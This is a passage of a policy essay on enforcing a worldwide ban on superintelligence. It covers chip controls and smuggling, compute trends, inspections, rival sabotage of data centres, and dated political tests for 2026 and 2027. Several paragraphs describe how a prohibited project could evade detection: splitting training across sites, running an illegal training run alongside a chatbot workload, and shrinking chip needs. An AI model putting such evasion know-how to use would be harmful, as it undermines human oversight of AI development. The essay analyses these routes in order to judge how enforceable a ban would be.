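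The large computers are also in few places. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in their dataset was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These shares are rough, because the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. The biggest system listed, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and needed as much electricity as about 250,000 homes.

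Drug production moves to places where the state is weak, but a weak state seldom has the power supply for a large data centre or the means to protect one. A superintelligence project would more likely find a haven in a rich country that refuses to join the ban. Nadelmann notes that such holdouts can greatly undermine a regime. Police can do little about them, so diplomats would have to address the problem.

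Controls on chips could still keep most private groups from building superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose treating advanced chips as governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that identified each buyer, inspectors would check the chips' locations against records, and a chip could disable itself if it crossed a border without authorization. The controls are meant to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but a ban would need much the same ones.

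Existing chip controls fail to prevent large-scale smuggling. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The United States had few officials checking where chips went, and a serious regime would hire more. But a chip, like heroin, is small and valuable, and it keeps working for years after officials lose track of it.

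The skill required is a stronger barrier to building superintelligence than to committing most crimes, because few people have it. But more people will acquire it, and AI will be able to do more of the work for them.

### Hiding a project

Miotti points out that data centres for powerful AI can use as much electricity as a small city and are easy to spot in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. A site of that size would probably not stay secret for long.

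But a satellite image doesn't show what the chips inside a building are computing. A company could run a popular chatbot on most of its chips and an illegal training run on the rest. Inspectors would need access to the site or reliable records from the chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI systems might eventually inspect companies, since they could read a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules. They call the idea speculative. It would first require an AI system that both sides trusted.

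Smaller projects are harder to spot. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 chips in about two months. Those chips would have drawn only a few megawatts, including cooling, which is within the range of an ordinary commercial building. Developers can also spread training across many sites. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a much weaker model on computers across three continents, using about 6 × 10²² operations. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for a run of that size but not ban it.

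Governments can hide much larger efforts than companies can. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organization. The convention had no inspectors. A defecting scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, gave Western governments their first detailed account of the programme in 1989.

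### Who would report it, and who wants it?

An attempt to build superintelligence has no victim to call the police until it succeeds, when it may be too late. This makes it more like drug dealing than hijacking. Insiders partly make up for the lack of a victim, because a large project would need many skilled people, and some of them might share the public's fears. Pasechnik's defection is an encouraging example because it exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but the programme had by then been running for well over a decade.

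Demand is the hardest condition to judge. Ordinary customers want useful software, and narrower AI could give them most of it. It is less likely to satisfy governments that want military superiority. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium partly because armed forces want the skills that would trigger it, such as hacking. They also think a treaty without verification would be ineffective, since each side would assume the other was cheating and continue its own development.

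Miotti replies that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower its own security forces. He is right if nobody can control superintelligence, because a government that understood this would not want it. But a government that thought it could keep control might see superintelligence as a route to lasting dominance, for which there is no substitute. The ban would then face a more determined and better-funded market than the ban on heroin does. Enforcement therefore depends at least as much on whether political and military leaders believe they could control superintelligence as on restricting access to chips.

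### How long the advantage would last

Miotti accepts that a ban can't rely forever on monitoring large data centres. He thinks better algorithms and more efficient chips could make such monitoring impossible, possibly within a few years.

DeepSeek's model, released less than two years after the original GPT-4, did better than it on most standard tests. By outside estimates, training the model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of GPT-4's total. That is close to the threefold yearly fall in required training compute cited in MIRI's draft.

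The table shows how such a trend could affect a ban, assuming purely for illustration that superintelligence would take 10²⁸ operations today. The numbers are based on the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and would be smaller with newer chips.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips needed to finish in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁸ | About 600,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | About 7,600 |
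| 8 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | About 90 |
| 12 | 1.9 × 10²² | About 1 |

On these assumptions, a project would now need one of the world's largest data centres. In four years it would need a cluster that smugglers could assemble, and in eight years, hardware that fits in a few racks. Starting from 10³⁰ operations instead would add only about four years to this timeline.

The later rows are probably too pessimistic. Nobody has shown that the trend can continue for 12 years, and a ban would slow progress by closing the laboratories that find better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the measured gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a violator with 90 chips would benefit less than the table implies.

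Open models, which anyone can download and modify, shorten the path further. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The practical gap may be wider, because Epoch's index relies on benchmarks and developers sometimes tune their models to do well on them. A ban could stop new releases, but violators could still start from the open models released before it took effect, and the longer a ban is delayed, the better those models will be.

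### When one violation is enough

The world can survive some failures of an ordinary ban. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, according to Hendrycks and his co-authors. Governments still had time to tighten controls on chemical weapons in response. Yudkowsky and Soares think there would be no second chance with superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors likewise write that a single loss of control would be enough to endanger humanity.

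Miotti cites nuclear weapons as an encouraging precedent because no country has used one in war since 1945. But Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired them despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty could still work after these four failures because a stored bomb does no damage. On the campaigners' own premises, a single failure would defeat a ban on superintelligence, so the ban could reach Nadelmann's stage five, with only a few obscure violators left, and still fail completely.

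The usual reply is that a ban would be useful even if it only delayed superintelligence. A hidden project would have fewer chips, staff and investors than a legal one, so it would take longer. In the meantime researchers might learn how to control superintelligence, which is the purpose of a moratorium. Other bans have often succeeded only in part. The economists Miron and Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that American alcohol consumption under Prohibition fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 per cent. Caulkins (2025), in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, warns that people who look at only one kind of prohibition can easily come to believe myths about all of them.

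A made-up example shows how much an imperfectly enforced ban could reduce the risk. Suppose that without a ban there is a one-in-five chance each year that somebody builds a superintelligence nobody can control. The chance of avoiding this for 20 years would be about 1 per cent. If a ban cut the yearly risk to one in fifty, that chance would rise to about 67 per cent. This is still far from safe, but most people who believed the 1 per cent figure would accept the improvement.

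The argument is weaker if careful developers could build superintelligence safely. A ban would stop them first, because they obey the law, and leave the attempt to people who don't. Those people would work in secret, without outside auditors or much time for testing. Someone who thinks carelessness is the main danger could therefore reasonably expect an imperfectly enforced ban to make things worse. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody can currently build superintelligence safely, so fewer attempts are better whoever makes them.

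### Catching violations early

A ban can work despite some cheating if it also forbids the steps towards superintelligence. Anyone who broke the 10²⁴ limit today would most likely produce a model weaker than the best ones now on sale, so inspectors would have time to find the project before it became dangerous.

The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly bases its inspection schedule on how long a cheat would need to turn stolen material into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month and of low-enriched uranium within about a year. An equivalent schedule for AI would require an estimate of how long a project needs to get from an illegal training run to superintelligence, and nobody has a reliable one.

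The interval could be short. Hendrycks and his co-authors calculate that if AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into one year. At that speed, a project could make about two and a half years of ordinary progress in the 90 days between updates to the chip lists in MIRI's draft. Inspectors would have to watch large sites continuously and intervene when a developer began to automate its research, well before they had proof that the result would be superintelligence.

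Drug control gives little reason for confidence in lists of precursors. Ekici reports that governments still don't control precursor chemicals efficiently, and that the number of new psychoactive substances rose from 126 to 450 between 2009 and 2014. Producers can avoid controls by making a substance that isn't listed yet. AI developers have already unintentionally found one way around a limit on training compute. Since late 2024 they have made models more capable partly by letting them reason for longer each time someone uses them, and that computation doesn't count as training.

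Advanced AI chips would still be much easier to control than drug precursors. Factories all over the world make acetic anhydride, which is used to produce heroin, for many legal purposes, while advanced AI chips come from a few factories that could record every chip. Monitoring would probably catch most large violations in time if it began while attempts to build superintelligence still needed tens of thousands of chips, but it would be much less reliable against a project that needed only 90 chips.

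### Sabotage instead of law

Hendrycks and his co-authors think rival powers may stop one another without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed about to gain dominance through AI, or to lose control of it, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin by spying and corrupting the training run, then launch cyberattacks on cooling or power, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this threat already exists, because a large data centre is hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

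Sabotage would enforce a limit without making anything a crime, so it would not move superintelligence along Nadelmann's scale. It also depends on much the same conditions as a ban, because a rival can't attack a project it hasn't found. Nuclear deterrence responds to a launch, which is hard to mistake, whereas a government considering sabotage would have to decide from stolen files that a training run had become intolerable, and then risk war on that judgment. The target might also learn to hide better. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb.

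Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They think the threat of attack would give each side a reason to accept inspections, so that its rivals didn't mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance. If that happened, governments would have set up an inspection system that a ban would also need before they had agreed to a ban.

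## What evidence would show a move to the next stage?

The best evidence that superintelligence had moved to a later stage would be a country with frontier developers giving something up to prevent superintelligence, such as a programme, a contract or the right to refuse inspections. Petitions, bills without government backing and city ordinances require little sacrifice from their supporters, so they tend to appear whether or not states are changing their positions. Americans voted heavily against data centres in November 2026, but mostly because of electricity, water and noise. The new Congress, the UN and the G20 could all provide stronger evidence in 2027, though none looks likely to.

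### The stage markers

Nadelmann described his stages but didn't set tests for when one ends and the next begins. The table's stage markers are observable events that count as evidence that an activity has reached a stage. They are inferences from his definitions, and someone else could reasonably set the minimums higher or lower.

| Move | Event | Minimum | Why it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI enters stage two | People condemn frontier development itself | Most Americans choose a ban over strict standards in repeated polls | Stage one lasts while critics object only to abuses |
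| | A large party promises to end it | The governing party or main opposition in a country with frontier developers | People who could act on the condemnation now share it |
| Superintelligence completes stage two | A government ends its support | The United States or China refuses money, contracts and computing power to companies that pursue superintelligence, including a current supplier | Open government involvement must become unacceptable |
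| | People condemn the attempt itself | Majorities in three countries choose a ban over strict regulation | The choice separates condemnation from caution |
| Superintelligence reaches late stage three | A government adopts a worldwide ban as policy | One national government tells its diplomats to seek it | The campaign has a sponsor that can invite other states |
| | Governments negotiate a ban | 40 states, including one with frontier developers or control over the chip supply | States with something to lose are at the table |
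| Superintelligence reaches stage four | Criminal statutes take effect | The United States and China | Most of the relevant companies and chips are there |
| | A convention takes effect | It obliges members to criminalize attempts, and both countries belong | Stage four needs coordination as well as national laws |
| | Officials enforce the ban | Inspectors check large data centres in both countries and act on violations | An unused statute criminalizes an activity only on paper |
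| Superintelligence reaches stage five | Attempts become rare | Five years of steady inspection find only a few small projects | A single quiet year could be luck |
| | Havens disappear | No country with large data centres tolerates an attempt | A protected project is not a marginal remnant |

A government can stop supporting something without outlawing it, as American law on embryo research shows. Since 1996, a clause in Congress's annual spending bills has barred the use of federal health money for research that destroys human embryos. Private laboratories may still do this research in most states. A similar clause on superintelligence would be a large step towards completing stage two, even though breaking it would not carry a prison sentence.

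Governments also cancel projects for reasons other than morality. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator already under construction in Texas, mainly because of its cost and without condemning particle physics. If a government cancelled a superintelligence project to save money, that would be weak evidence of a move to the next stage unless it also objected to others continuing the work.

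The polling minimums are high because support for a ban fell sharply when the AI Policy Institute also offered voters mandatory standards. On that evidence, frontier AI is far from reaching its marker. No pollster seems to have offered the same choice about superintelligence alone. A poll that did would be cheap, and more useful than another survey asking whether people are worried.

The figure of 40 states is based on the Oslo talks on cluster munitions, which began with 46. The condition about developers and chips is meant to exclude a meeting of countries with nothing at stake. Britain would meet it because of Google DeepMind, and the Netherlands because of ASML.

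Requiring both the United States and China at stage four is stricter than Nadelmann's own wording, which requires only that police and criminal law reach "throughout much of the world". A simple count of countries, which is one way to read that phrase, seems a poor test for an activity that so few of them host. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 members, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. A similar treaty on superintelligence could outlaw it in most countries while American and Chinese companies kept building it.

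Stage five is the hardest to observe. Five discoveries in a year could mean that inspectors had caught five of six secret projects or five of fifty. Random checks would help estimate the total. If inspectors searched a random tenth of all possible sites and found two projects, the total would probably be closer to twenty than two. A fall in discoveries is also weak evidence if the government has been dismissing inspectors.

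### Strong and weak evidence

In a 1997 article on how governments show that they mean what they say, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between "sinking costs" and "tying hands". A government sinks costs when it accepts a loss immediately, for example by mobilizing troops. It ties its hands when it ensures that backing out later would hurt it, for example by staking its reputation on a public promise. Closing a superintelligence programme would sink costs, while ratifying a treaty with intrusive inspections would tie a government's hands. September's White House accord does little of either, since the companies keep developing frontier AI and face no legal penalty for abandoning their commitments.

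President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is a good example of strong evidence. He renounced them in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and the United States destroyed its stocks before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Anyone tracking a ban on these weapons could reasonably have moved the American government forward a stage on that basis. Because such a sacrifice is good evidence only about the state that makes it, it would have been a mistake to move the Soviet government forward too, given its secret programme.

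An action that requires a government to give something up is stronger evidence of a change in its position, because the action is less likely to happen otherwise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a government has turned against superintelligence. A backbencher might introduce a ban 90 per cent of the time if the government had turned and 60 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Seeing the bill should then raise the observer's estimate only to about 14 per cent. The government might cancel a major supplier's contract over superintelligence 30 per cent of the time if it had turned, but only 1 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Seeing a cancellation, without the bill, should raise the estimate from 10 to about 77 per cent. Seeing no cancellation should lower it only to about 7 per cent, so a lack of strong evidence doesn't prove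 that nothing has changed. The real percentages would differ, but a cancellation is probably still much stronger evidence than a backbencher's bill.

By this standard, signatures, private bills and Bloomington's ordinance are weak evidence about governments. More ordinances would strengthen the evidence, but less than proportionally, because campaigners can copy the text from city to city. A vote by one house of Congress would be stronger evidence, because its members would have to defend it to voters and donors. Signatures are still useful for judging public opinion, which is a separate part of stage two.

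A country without frontier developers gives up almost nothing by banning superintelligence, so its statute would also be fairly weak evidence, though it could still serve as a model for other countries. A ban passed despite opposition is stronger evidence. In Garcia's account, for example, Belgium banned cluster munitions despite resentment from its NATO allies and strong resistance from arms manufacturers.

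### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*, published by the election-tracking site Ballotpedia. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that favoured or supported them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra reviews.

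The figure Landes cited, about 33 restrictive measures, is therefore wrong or at least out of date. It probably comes from an incomplete early count, since The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported "at least 33" successes out of 41. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consulting firm's count of 44 approved restrictive measures, which is hard to reconcile with the others. Ballotpedia's figure is more credible because Ballotpedia classifies all the measures by type. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* also gives 40 of 41.

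Of the 27 successful measures, five were complete bans on data centres and twelve were partial bans, which typically cover only large sites. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. The rest dealt with zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees, or were non-binding expressions of opposition.

Voters' reasons were mostly local. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Ohioans feared rising electricity bills and didn't want noise, pollution and heavy water use nearby. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, found similar worries elsewhere, as well as concern about how much land the sites take up. People with these objections might well accept a data centre that generated its own power, even if it trained the most capable AI in the world. Someone who thinks building superintelligence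 is an outrage would still find that data centre unacceptable.

The measures are also poorly designed for stopping frontier AI, which is consistent with their having a different aim. Many apply only to data centres above 25 megawatts. By rough arithmetic, a site that size could run about 18,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and repeat GPT-4's training in about a month. A company could therefore build a legal data centre and use it to exceed the compute threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill. According to WVXU, Ohio projects with permits will largely go ahead, and according to National Law Review, existing sites could charge higher rents because they will face less new competition.

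The backlash is nevertheless large and still growing. By 13 November, the side favouring limits had won 46 of the year's 47 votes, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Four more votes were due in December, including two in Clarksville, Arkansas, on bonds of up to $55 billion in total. Even there, voters would be deciding how to finance the projects rather than whether anyone may train AI. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants an immediate moratorium on data centres. A moratorium in Texas would affect the industry much more than one in a small Maine town, but it would still be a look-alike if she justified it by the strain on the grid.

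Measures passed for other reasons can still help a prohibition. In 1806, British abolitionists supported a law that stopped British merchants from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. They presented it as a way to weaken Britain's enemies in wartime and avoided humanitarian arguments. The law ended much of the British slave trade and made complete abolition easier the following year. Opponents of superintelligence could use anger over data centres in the same way. This would gain them allies and slow construction, but it would not show that those allies also opposed superintelligence.

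A local vote would count towards stage two if the measure distinguished between data centres by what they compute. For example, a town could allow a site that stores hospital records and forbid one that trains models above a certain size. None of the measures Bonatesta describes does this.

### The midterms, company pauses and other look-alikes

Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress is evidence that voters want AI regulated, though it is uncertain how much the issue contributed to the result. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites an NBC News exit poll in which 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so some of these voters may have been thinking only about data centres' effect on their electricity bills. *What Trump has said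 about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports a pre-election finding by the Alliance for Secure AI that 81 per cent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. That figure may overstate support for regulation, because few people would say they opposed safety.

The winners' own proposals are better evidence. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants a technical agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates a legal industry by deciding which drugs companies may sell. Representative Yassamin Ansari did call on 4 November for a ban on superintelligence to top the Democratic agenda. Greg Casar replied "Yes!" the next day, but he was already the ban's House sponsor, so his reply added little evidence.

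A company's pause does not by itself show that a norm has changed. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. After a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, and the biotechnology industry grew out of it. The pause was sincere, but it led to regulation rather than prohibition. A pause at an AI company would be stronger evidence if the company could not end it alone, for instance because it had given an outside body control over when training could restart.

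The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence," so an American agreement with China on "super intelligence" could look like a move to the next stage but turn out to cover chatbots, cyberattacks or drones. It would count as evidence of a move only if its text limited how capable a system may become. The presidents' Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would not count.

### Signs of movement backwards

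The clearest reversal would be a national programme to build superintelligence. Such a programme is plausible, since in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence. If Congress funded such a programme, open government sponsorship would increase and stage two would be further from completion.

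Trump wrote around the time of the midterms that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", according to MeriTalk. Given how he uses the term, this is more evidence that he supports the industry than a sign of a reversal. A budget line for systems that outperform every human would be much stronger evidence of a reversal.

Higher levels of government could also override bans passed by lower ones. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* argues that Congress is now far less likely to override state AI laws, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Trump's Justice Department can still challenge those laws in court, and Indiana's legislature could forbid cities to regulate AI. Overturning Bloomington's ordinance would be weak evidence, for the same reason that passing it was. It would be stronger evidence if legislators defended the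 pursuit of superintelligence when they overturned it, rather than just wanting one set of rules for the whole state.

After governments agree to a ban, the signs to watch for are exemptions and withdrawals. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection, and Japan resumed it in 2019 after leaving the commission. The suspension remains in place, but the countries most interested in whaling no longer observe it. In a ban on superintelligence, an exemption for military laboratories would probably do the most damage, because governments that wanted to continue would move the work into those laboratories.

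Lifting a moratorium on superintelligence would not be a reversal if the conditions for lifting it had been met, since people had supported it on those terms. But if governments lifted it because a rival was catching up, superintelligence would have moved back towards stage one.

### Dated tests

| When | Event | Result that would change the placement | Result that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami | Trump and Xi agree in writing to negotiate a limit on AI's capabilities (late stage three) | They open the incident channel |
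| From January 2027 | New US Congress | A law ends federal support for the pursuit of superintelligence (completes stage two) or makes it a crime (part of stage four) | Hearings, incident reports or a "kill switch" law |
| 2027 | UN Global Dialogue in New York, then the General Assembly from September | The Assembly opens negotiations on a ban, and a country with developers or chips takes part (late stage three) | A resolution in favour of safe AI |
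| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 summit in Manchester | Members agree to negotiate a ban (late stage three) | A compact on transparency and testing |

The Miami summit will probably change nothing. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Xi plans to attend, which would give him and Trump a chance to put their Shenzhen understanding in writing. It also counts the opening of the incident channel as concrete progress. That is a fair test of whether the two governments can work together, but not of whether they are moving towards a ban. No date for a further meeting on AI in 2027 seems to be public, but the same test applies whenever they next meet.

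In Congress, the ban's sponsors need to reintroduce their bill and then win over their own party. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the bill as gaining support but doubts whether moderate Democrats will back it. The bill will also have many competitors, as AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that lawmakers plan many bills on AI systems and data centres. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review. These efforts would strengthen oversight of an industry that the lawmakers overseeing it still consider legitimate.

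The most plausible strong evidence from this Congress would be a clause in a spending or defence bill that denies money to any company trying to build superintelligence. A separate bill to ban superintelligence seems unlikely to win enough votes to override a veto, and Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. A clause in a spending bill has a better chance, because a president who vetoes the bill risks closing parts of his own government. National Law Review suggests this route for AI bills in general, and the embryo clause passed the same way. Such a clause would still be a surprise, given how much the Pentagon now relies on the companies it would target.

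A committee vote on the ban would be notable, especially if Republicans supported it. Passage by the House would be the strongest sign yet that American politicians had come to see the pursuit of superintelligence as wrong. But stage two would not be complete while the government kept funding the companies.

At the UN, the General Assembly is a more important test than the Global Dialogue, which exists to exchange views. The Assembly can open treaty negotiations by majority vote, and no country has a veto. It did so for nuclear weapons in December 2016, when 113 states voted in favour and 35, including the United States, voted against. A similar vote on superintelligence would give the campaign its treaty conference. If the countries with frontier developers and those that control the chip supply all stayed away, the result would probably resemble the nuclear treaty, which no nuclear-armed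 state has joined.

Britain's G20 presidency is the test most likely to produce a document. Before the Miami meeting, the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Burnham then wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" on his four guardrails at the summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to late November 2027. The G20 does not make treaties, and it works by consensus, so either Trump or Xi could keep a ban out of the text.

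A senior figure familiar with the British discussions spoke of building something like a "coalition of the willing", according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. The parliamentarians who wrote to Burnham in September used the same phrase for a group of countries that would seek a ban, but Burnham's officials appear to mean a group that would agree on common standards. Their reported model is Gordon Brown's G20 presidency in 2009, when governments responded to the financial crisis with tighter rules for banks.

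The compact's effect could still depend on its wording. A duty to report on how people keep control of AI would only regulate the industry, but a duty to prove control before training much more capable systems would amount to the moratorium that Burnham has so far stopped short of proposing.
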